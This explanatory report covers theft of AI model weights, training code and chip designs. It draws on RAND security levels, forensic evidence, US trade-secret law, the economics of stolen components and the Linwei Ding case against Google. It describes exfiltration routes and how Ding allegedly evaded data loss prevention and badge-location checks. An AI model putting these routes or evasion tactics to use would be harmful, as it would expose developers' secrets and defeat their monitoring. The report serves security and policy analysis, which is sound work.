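# Theft of AI model weights and source code by insiders and intruders: how stolen components are identified and why rivals want them

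## What can be taken from an AI developer, and by whom

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Developers produce the weights through training, in which a program feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts the numbers to improve its output. Anyone who copies the weights gets the trained model without having to train it. Most leading developers therefore keep the weights of their best models secret, along with their source code, their training records and, if they design hardware, their chip plans. Employees have taken such material, customers have leaked it and hackers have tried to steal it, though some of the people accused deny the accusations.

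How a component is stolen and how much evidence the theft leaves depend a good deal on the component's size and how many people handle it every day.

### The parts, in the order a developer makes them

AI developers have less exclusive control over their training data than over anything else they use, because they scrape much of it from the public web or buy it from commercial aggregators. RAND, an American research organisation, made this point in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, whose terms for attackers and security levels later work has adopted. It also repeated a rumour that the training data for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, came to more than 10 terabytes (10 million megabytes).

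Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through, along with logs, settings, data mix proportions, the graders that score a model's answers, and notes on experiments. A checkpoint is at least as big as the finished weights, but most of the rest is text, and a list of settings can fit on a page. The research team works with all of this daily.

The training code is also small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, gives a range from a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a complete custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. At 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines take up two megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. Researchers, the engineers who make the code faster and the staff who keep the machines running all need it. The model's architecture,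 the arrangement of its layers, is even smaller, and RAND observed that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Sending one terabyte at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. RAND considered this size an advantage for defenders, because large transfers are easier to notice or block. Access can also be restricted, since few people need to read the file directly. They query the model or start jobs that use it, and software can handle these requests without exposing the weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware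 and laptops.

Serving code loads the finished weights and answers users' requests. It contains much of the know-how that makes a model fast and cheap to run, such as quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. Like training code, it is usually only megabytes in size, and product engineers work on it. Some customers run a model on their own machines, which puts both the weights and the serving code outside the developer's buildings.

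The lowest layer of an AI developer's technology is its chips and the software that makes thousands of them act as one computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, describes this layer at Google. The company buys some of its AI chips and designs others, the TPUs (Tensor Processing Units). It also builds the machines that hold them and the network cards that move data between them, and a cluster management system assigns jobs to the hardware. The secrets at this layer are design documents and specifications. Google restricted access to the ones in the case to employees whose duties related to them. Ding allegedly took a little over 1,000 files in total.

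### Routes out

RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine groups ranging from software flaws to armed break-ins. The known cases involved only a few of these methods.

An employee who already has access can copy files to a personal cloud account, a removable drive or a private laptop. An outsider may be behind the theft, and RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. An employee who is about to leave has a further reason to copy files and somewhere to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees separately, and their experts rated this risk as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

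Weights can also leak through a customer or research partner with early access. The developer shares them under an agreement, and someone at the receiving organization posts the file or passes it on. By 2024, RAND had cited one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

Outsiders often start by tricking an employee into giving up a password or by finding an exposed access key. They then extend their access until they reach a system with something worth taking. The first system they compromise can be far removed from the target. The intruders at LastPass, which makes a password manager, started by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for that flaw had been available for more than two years. Attackers can also come through a vendor that holds the developer's information, a service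 the developer relies on, or an open-source package that its engineers build into their own code.

RAND's list also includes distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs without obtaining the stronger model's weights. Distillation leaves different traces and raises different legal questions from copying files.

### Classes of attacker and security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 should probably stop an attacker of class OC3.

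| Class | People, time and budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
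| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure decades in the making | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

In the third row, RAND grouped a lone employee with a ten-person hacking team because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures differ. SL2, which corresponds to following ordinary industry practice well, does not cover insiders, so a company at that level can have little protection against its own staff. RAND warned that insiders are among the biggest risks for an SL2 system.

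At security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale, a developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights, gives those who still have access an interface that makes copying hard, monitors for unusual behaviour and plants decoys. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible".

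These levels are more a shared vocabulary than a measurement. They are based on interviews with 32 experts and rough averages of what those experts thought feasible. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The 2024 study also left out source code and training data, although many of the accusations involve documents and code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues filled much of that gap in July 2026. They kept the five attacker classes and added five "insight security levels" for techniques and design knowledge, whether held in code, in documents or in people's heads. They list 44 attack routes, including six new ones, such as coaxing secrets out of an employee in conversation and reading a screen over someone's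 shoulder. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it.

Other work has concentrated on the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into a standard for data centres, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes a national effort to reach it. Another RAND study examines how the US government could get developers to comply with security standards, drawing on the nuclear, chemical and health care industries.

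### Evidence against a person

A developer that suspects a theft has to connect the missing material to somebody. The Ding indictment lists Google's safeguards and describes how the defendant allegedly got round them.

Transfer logs record which account moved which file, where to and when. They are the most direct evidence of copying, though they identify only an account and a device, and someone else may have been using both. They are also useful only once someone reads them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ding's uploads to a personal account began in May 2022. Google found them in its records at the end of December 2023, after learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

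Data loss prevention software is supposed to monitor transfers as they happen and raise an alert when one matches its rules for suspicious activity. Prosecutors alleged that Ding pasted the contents of Google's files into the Apple Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that no files were taken. An alert shows that a transfer happened, but not why. When Google detected later uploads, Ding told an investigator that he meant the files to serve as evidence of his work at the company.

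Badge and location records show where a person's badge and devices were, but not necessarily where the person was. Google's system automatically compared badge scans with account logins and raised an "Impossible Location Signal" if someone badged in at one place while their account logged in from another. But camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days when Ding was in China.

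Device forensics, the examination of seized laptops, phones and cloud accounts, shows what a person kept. It may also recover messages and drafts that are relevant to motive. Finding a file in a private account does not prove that anyone at a rival company opened it. Forensics also cannot recover what someone memorised, which matters when the secret is only a few sentences long.

Decoys and marked copies have to be prepared in advance. A decoy is a file or system that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so any access to it is suspect. In a canary trap, the owner gives each recipient a slightly different version of a document, often with a small falsehood in it, and sees which version turns up outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place document watermarks at their third level and canary traps at their fourth. A marked copy identifies its recipient, but someone else may have taken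 and leaked it. The method also fails if the leaked text never surfaces or if the leaker rewrites it.

### The two US offences

American prosecutors have two main charges available, and both require the material to be a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* gives federal juries in the western states a three-part test. The information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. A new combination of public facts can qualify, and so can facts an employee takes away in memory, but the skills and talents an employee develops on the job cannot. Much of the argument over engineers who change employers is about whether they took such facts or only their skills.

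For theft of trade secrets, 18 U.S.C. 1832, the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* lists four elements:

1. The defendant meant to turn a trade secret to the economic advantage of somebody besides its owner.
2. The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or one intended for it.
3. The defendant intended or knew that the offence would injure an owner of the secret.
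4. The defendant knowingly stole the secret, copied or transmitted it without authorisation, or received it knowing that someone had stolen it.

Economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831, covers the same acts as trade secret theft under section 1832. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, however, the defendant must have intended or known that the actions would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Any kind of benefit counts, and prosecutors need not prove the economic purpose, link to commerce or injury to the owner that section 1832 requires. A foreign company is an "instrumentality" only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it, so helping a private firm abroad is not enough. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section sets a maximum prison term of 15 years, compared with 10 for theft under section 1832.

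In January 2026, a jury convicted the engineer Ding on seven counts of espionage and seven of theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew the theft would do so, but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported.

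Neither offence requires that a rival used the secret. Unauthorised copying is enough if the defendant had the required state of mind. For an attempt or a conspiracy, prosecutors do not have to prove that the information was a trade secret, provided the defendant reasonably believed that it was. Logs and badge records mostly help prove what the defendant did, so prosecutors need other evidence of intent, such as job offers, pitches to investors and false statements to the employer.

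### Two meanings of attribution

"Attribution" can mean identifying who took something or determining where a suspect component came from. Evidence of who took it lies mainly in the victim's systems and on the suspect's devices. To determine where a component came from, an analyst compares it with the supposed original, for example by looking for a fingerprint, a feature of the original that survives in modified copies.

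Whether someone stole a component and whether another company used it are separate questions. Prosecutors won Ding's conviction for theft without having to find Google's designs in anyone else's data centre. An analyst may also establish that one company's model derives from another's weights without identifying a thief, perhaps because there was no theft. The owner may have published the weights for anyone to use, and the dispute may be about a missing credit or a breach of the licence. Two models can also resemble each other because both descend from the same public model, in which case neither developer took anything from the other.

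## What stolen weights, code and training records are worth to a rival

A stolen component is worth about what the rival would otherwise have paid for the same result, minus the cost of putting the component to use. The developer's own spending is therefore a rough upper limit on its value. That limit falls over time as newer techniques and free models appear. A rival that sells products also risks someone recognising the stolen component in them.

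### Final weights

A model's weights are the most expensive file an AI developer makes. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that by July 2026 the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in hardware and energy. That was about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly a doubling every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a faster growth rate of 3.5 times a year.

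These sums cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Developers use far more compute (chip time) on earlier work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. These shares are rough because Denain and Wu inferred the cost of each run from estimates of its size, the efficiency of the chips and the rental price. Without MiniMax's Hailuo video models, for example, its share would drop to about 12%.

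Budgets have since grown considerably. Epoch AI cited a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, and *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) gave one of around $19 billion for 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI took to cover all its R&D compute. A thief who copies the final weights gets the result of this kind of spending without paying for it.

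A thief still needs chips and serving code to run a stolen model. In July 2026 the largest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, was Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, so a single copy needs at least ten chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, and a business with many customers needs many copies. Open-source programs can run the common architectures, but a thief who took the weights of a model with an unusual architecture without its code would have to rebuild the missing parts.

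Chips are available to rent but expensive at short notice, so a thief with no long-term contracts could easily pay more to run a model than its owner does. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and blamed it mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for model output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing three- to fourfold.

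Weights also lose value within months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by December DeepSeek V3, which was free to download, had come within two points of it on a composite score from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models of the day within a year. Prices also fall. Anthropic told investors that cheaper new versions and contract discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan.

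Whether anyone notices the theft depends on what the thief does with the model. Outsiders can query the model and look for resemblances if a company sells access to it, or compare the weights directly if the company publishes them. They can't examine a model that an intelligence agency runs in its own building. Further training can obscure the resemblance, and distillation can produce a similar model without any copied weights.

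### Training code, data mixes and failed experiments

Weights are less useful to a rival building its own next model than the training code, the settings, the proportions of different kinds of data, and the notes on what did not work. Most of the expense of developing a model goes into finding out what works. Denain and Wu estimate that about nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released. A rival with records of failed experiments can avoid paying to repeat them.

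How much of that spending a rival could avoid is uncertain. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier, which can learn from the leaders, should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was about the same as OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax spent over three-quarters of its R&D compute on work other than final runs. But companies usually learn from a competitor through papers, rumours and the behaviour of its models. A rival with the training logs could see which settings failed, at what size and by how much, so it could save considerably more than MiniMax's figures suggest.

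A rival needs chips, engineers and comparable data to use a stolen training recipe. The data may be the hardest part to replace. In February 2026 Epoch AI argued that most gains in training efficiency may come from better data rather than better algorithms. A stolen list of data proportions is of limited use to a company that lacks the purchased and synthetic data on the list.

The gain can also depend on the size of the run. Epoch AI's February analysis described an experiment that compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same result in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. A technique like this is worth most to a rival that can afford big runs.

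Training recipes go out of date as the field learns to train models with less compute. Researchers measure this as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and their estimates vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held the data and model size fixed and got a low figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected three estimates that nearly agree, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. That method suits a rival that is catching up better than it suits a leader.

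| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | about 18 months |
| The three similar estimates | about 3 to 4 times | 6 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times (80% range: 2 to 50) | under 4 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2 months |

Epoch AI qualified its guess by noting that few developers publish how much compute they use and that existing estimates largely miss improvements in the later stages of training.

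Outsiders are unlikely to detect that a rival is using a stolen training recipe, because the rival runs the code on its own machines and releases a model with different weights. Even if the model seems cheap for its quality, good engineering could explain that as plausibly as theft.

### Reinforcement learning environments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The environment is the setting in which the model works, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people who make or use environments, report that a simple copy of a website costs around $20,000 and a good replica of a product like Slack about $300,000, while individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments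 in a year.

Environments are unusual in having a market price for exclusivity. Two founders of companies that sell them each said independently that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A developer that could buy a replica for $300,000 might therefore pay another $900,000 to $1.2 million to keep it from everyone else, and a theft would end that exclusivity. The rival gains less than the developer loses, because it can often order something similar from a vendor. It saves the non-exclusive price and the months of work needed to make a grader hard to cheat.

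To train on stolen tasks, a thief needs a working reinforcement learning system and a lot of compute. Barber and Denain quoted one estimate that the compute costs about $2,400 per task. Logs of successful attempts are easier to use because a developer can train a model to imitate them directly, without a grader. One founder said that companies behind the frontier tend to prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up.

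Training environments stay useful longer than most secrets. Developers buy them once, reuse them for later models, and feed logs from earlier runs back into training, as SemiAnalysis reported. The tasks in them lose their usefulness sooner. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A rival's use of stolen environments would be hard to detect because its model would just get better at spreadsheets, which many developers are training for anyway.

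### Chip and cluster designs

Designs for chips and clusters, such as the documents Ding took from Google, are useful to far fewer companies. A thief has to adapt the chip design, find a factory that can make it, obtain memory and networking equipment, and build a data centre to house it all. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre as $38 billion, and Epoch AI puts the construction time at about two years. High-bandwidth memory alone makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, and stolen designs don't help a thief obtain it.

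The delay reduces the benefit. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, so after two years the same money buys more than twice as much. A leading design can be ordinary by the time a copy is running. Cluster software is quicker to adapt, and a company that already operates thousands of chips might use some of the software's ideas within weeks.

If the rival sells its chips, analysts can buy one and take it apart, so a copied design is easier to detect than a copied recipe. A company that uses the chips only in its own data centres avoids that risk.

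### What an employee remembers

The cheapest way to get know-how is often to hire someone who has it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) put the pay of an early-career researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Established researchers can cost far more, but even a very large salary is small compared with the cost of a training run. A new employee can also adapt an idea to a different system and explain why the obvious alternatives failed, which is hard to learn from a file.

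Employees can legally keep much of this knowledge when they leave. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, a fact an employee remembers can be a trade secret, but skill and talent developed on the job cannot. If a researcher remembers that a particular mix of data ruined a large training run, the former employer might be able to claim that result as a trade secret, provided it had kept the result secret and its secrecy made it valuable. The employer could not claim the researcher's better judgement about data, even if the failed run had improved it.

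Employers have limited ways to stop an employee from joining a rival. California, where many AI developers are based, voids most agreements not to compete. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court may place conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. An employer that sues therefore has to identify particular secrets, which is much easier when the employee copied files than when they only remember the information.

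A fact that an employee remembers can lose its value very quickly, and sometimes a rival needs only to know that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Epoch AI discussed both cases as examples of knowledge spreading between developers. When ideas spread this quickly, it is hard to prove that one came from a new hire.

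### One set of weights against one recipe

Suppose the final training run of a frontier model costs $300 million. One rival steals the weights. Another, which trains one new model a year, steals a recipe that halves the compute needed to train each of its next three models. The recipe's value depends on how long it stays useful and how fast training costs grow.

| What the rival takes | Assumption | Compute saved |
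|---|---|---|
| Weights | It skips one final run | $300 million |
| Weights | It also skips the experiments, at OpenAI's 2024 ratio | about $3 billion |
| Recipe | It uses the recipe for one model, then everyone has it | $150 million |
| Recipe | Three models at $300 million each | $450 million |
| Recipe | Three models, each costing twice as much as the last | $1.05 billion |
| Recipe | Three models, each costing 3.5 times as much as the last | $2.5 billion |

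If costs stay level, the recipe is worth as much as one final training run by the second model and more by the third. Level costs are plausible, since Epoch AI noted that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The $3 billion figure for weights is too high for most rivals. OpenAI's experiments also informed its later models, and a company that starts behind would not have repeated all of them.

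A stolen recipe can lose its value quickly. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold progress a year, which means the field as a whole halves the compute it needs in under four months. The rival might therefore have found something as good on its own before its second model. But if the stolen technique works alongside the rival's own improvements, the saving continues until competitors have it too.

Stolen weights also save a rival time, because they are ready to use at once, while a training run takes perhaps three months. A company that has only the recipe must still do that run and pay the other half of the bill. For a rival that could never have afforded a $300 million run, stealing the weights provides a model it had no other way to get.

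### The argument over what to protect first

RAND's 2024 study gave priority to protecting the weights. They hold the results of a developer's data, algorithms and computing in one file, and anyone who has it can use the model without the developer's restrictions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought algorithmic secrets were the more urgent problem. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published the same year, he argued that the leading companies were already working out how to build much more powerful systems, and that a rival state could apply the same methods on its own clusters. He expected theft of weights to become critical later, when those systems existed. RAND's 2026 follow-up, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, treated insights as something to protect in their own right.

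A more sceptical view is that theft adds little to what rivals already get from papers, new hires and distillation. The progress of open-weight models partly tests all these views. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on a general index of ability. The gap looks wider in some areas. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October, and that a British government institute put it at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better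 guide, although there are only eight of them.

On these figures, a thief who took the best released model in 2026 would have gained a lead of about four to ten months over a free download. For a company selling a chatbot, that lead shrinks with every new release. For a spy agency that wants to break into networks before their owners fix them, a few months may be reason enough to steal the model. Free models are already useful for such attacks, though. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. The case for guarding weights is strongest for unreleased models, which these comparisons leave out.

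The best evidence for ranking secret training methods as the most valuable thing to steal comes from two models in Epoch AI's data. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after using an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train it. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than a seventh as much compute, yet it scored slightly higher, 150 against 147. Both compute figures are speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. But if the figures are about right, xAI had plenty of chips and would have gained a great deal from OpenAI's methods.

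But such an advantage may not last. Less than six months after GPT-5 was released, Moonshot, a company with far fewer chips, got close to it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Some of that efficiency may come from distillation, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models.

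Epoch AI examined how far such copying could take a company with a tenth of a leader's compute. Distillation looked the most promising. It might cut the compute a company needs severalfold, and it takes little data. About 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But distilled models often know less, the company still has to do its own reinforcement learning, and a leader can withhold its best model from the public. Leaders also benefit from published ideas and staff moves. Epoch AI concluded that all this probably would not make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

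The same arithmetic would apply to stolen recipes. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need more than three separate techniques that each halve the compute needed for training, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. A rival with as many chips as the leader might need only one such technique to catch up. The most likely buyers of a stolen recipe are therefore other large developers, which can also hire the people who wrote it.

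## Google and Linwei Ding: documents on AI supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run AI jobs efficiently in its data centres. Three years later, while looking for a job in China, he began copying confidential files about those data centres to a personal account. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage. The judge later let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions, partly because of the order of events.

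### The uploads and the two start-ups

The Wire China traced Ding's job search to August 2020, when he started exchanging messages with a Chinese recruiter. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without much success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. After a promising interview at another company, its technical department pointed out that Google builds most of its own infrastructure, so someone used to it might not adapt well elsewhere. Google's documents might likewise be less useful to a company with different infrastructure.

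Ding's successful contact was with Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up whose chairman, Yuan Ye, wanted a chief technology officer. Ding and Yuan spoke by video in May 2022. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files from Google's network to his personal account, and two more rounds of uploads in June and July brought the total to nearly 600. Prosecutors later identified 55 of these as trade secrets. In June Rongshu formally offered him the post at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding accepted and never told Google.

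In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding on the messaging app WeChat whether he knew Google's internal document library and would tell Rongshu's software group about it. Ding replied that he knew it completely but would rather talk about it when he got back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not" once someone has left the job. The law draws roughly the same line between an employer's secrets and an employee's skill, but the exchange is awkward for Ding because he evidently knew the documents were confidential and had already copied hundreds of them.

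Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and from December he took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. The company had been working on privacy computing, which lets companies use data without exposing it, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed its plans. By February 2023 Yuan and Ding were discussing a document called "Plan C", a plan to buy a large number of AI chips, preferably from Nvidia, and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They named the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing", and tried to raise $5 million to $8 million.

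The investors they met in April, including IDG Capital and the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, turned them down. Sinovation Ventures, another of the firms, complained that the pitch left out many technical points and needed more detail on implementation. Ding had been copying Google's files for eleven months by then, so either he did not use them for the pitch or they did not help much.

Ding left Rongshu in late April and made the last of this series of uploads on 2 May. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, on behalf of his own company, also called Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he had founded the company by that day, while The Wire China reported that he incorporated it in October. It had two full-time employees and one part-time.

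Prosecutors alleged that Ding deceived the incubator, MiraclePlus, as well as Google. MiraclePlus asked for a product demonstration, and in August 2023 Ding uploaded a video from his work computer and made it viewable to anyone with the link. A MiraclePlus executive watched it three days later. According to prosecutors, the technology in the video was Google's. They also said that Ding had listed as a reference a Google vice president he had never met, supplied an email address that Ding controlled, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a scheduled reference call. It is unclear whether anyone made that call.

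MiraclePlus accepted the company and, in November 2023, took a seven per cent stake in it. Ding, whom Google still employed as a mid-level engineer, pitched Zhisuan at the incubator's investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. On one slide, he described himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform of tens of thousands of "cards" (AI chips). Five days later, he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

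### The seven categories of trade secret

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. A replacement indictment in February 2025 divided the material into seven categories, with one count of theft and one of espionage for each.

| Category | What the documents describe |
|---|---|
| 1. TPU chip | Instruction sets and internal specifications for the four main parts of Google's own AI chip |
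| 2. TPU systems | Design, performance and operation of the chips, the machines that hold them and the systems built from those machines |
| 3. TPU software | Software that manages each chip, lets chips communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
| 4. GPU systems | Design, performance and operation of the machines and systems that Google builds around purchased GPUs |
| 5. GPU software | Software that lets GPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
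| 6. SmartNIC chip | Specifications for a chip component that moves data quickly across large networks |
| 7. SmartNIC software | Design of the networking software that runs on the card |

The four parts in the first category are the main processor, a second processor for sparse calculations (in which most values are zero), the connection to memory, and the link that carries data between TPUs. A SmartNIC is a network card that takes over networking tasks from a server's central processor.

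Zhisuan proposed to develop a cluster management system, a program that divides work among thousands of chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips have to split the calculation and keep exchanging results. If the network is slow or the program divides the work badly, expensive chips sit idle. An engineer writing such a program needs to know how the chips calculate, how quickly they access memory and how data moves between machines. Ding's documents covered all of this for two kinds of chip.

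The GPU documents fit the product best, because Google buys its GPUs from another company and Zhisuan would have done the same. The network card contains a component that Google designed, which a start-up would have had to replace with something it could buy. A company running Nvidia chips could have borrowed ideas from the TPU documents but could hardly have used the software unchanged. Those documents would have been more useful to someone designing a new chip. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that Ding also intended to collaborate on custom AI chips.

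Prosecutors described Google's own cluster management system as the "brain" of its data centres. None of the seven categories covers it by name, though the third and fifth come closest. Ding's job gave him access to the hardware and software in question, so the match between the files and his product partly reflects which files he was allowed to open.

Some of the chip designs had more obvious value to larger companies than to a start-up with three employees, which could not manufacture a TPU. Reuters reported that Google meant those designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own chips and compete with it in cloud computing, and to make it less dependent on Nvidia.

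### 105 documents out of 1,255

According to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, the government counted 1,255 documents that Ding took, with an estimated 14,000 pages, but built its trade secret case on only 105 of them, about one in twelve. A document can be confidential under company rules without meeting the legal definition of a trade secret, and prosecutors had to prove that each document they listed met that definition.

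The defence argued that even the 105 documents did not qualify as trade secrets. Lora Krsulich, one of Ding's lawyers, told the jurors to hold the government to its burden of proof on each document separately. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that the jury also had to mark on the verdict form which documents it considered stolen trade secrets.

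Ding's lawyers presented him as a habitual note-taker who wanted to remember the work he had done. He kept notes on his personal life in the same application, including a summary of a self-help book. They also said that people in Silicon Valley commonly look to leave big technology companies to start businesses, and that being a bad employee is not a crime. Ding had given FBI agents a similar explanation when they searched his home, telling them that he took confidential notes only for his career. The jury never heard this because the judge ruled the interview inadmissible. The agents had not read Ding his rights, although he could reasonably have believed that he was not free to leave.

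Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, reviewed the 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from them. His conclusion is relevant to what the files were worth to a rival, and it fits the doubts of the company that thought Google's engineers might not adapt. It is weaker as a defence against the charge of theft, because a specification can save a competitor months of trial and error even if it is not enough to rebuild the machine.

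Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them, and they did not need such evidence to convict him of theft. The closest thing to proof that Google's technology reached an outsider is the demonstration video, a recording of Ding explaining the technology.

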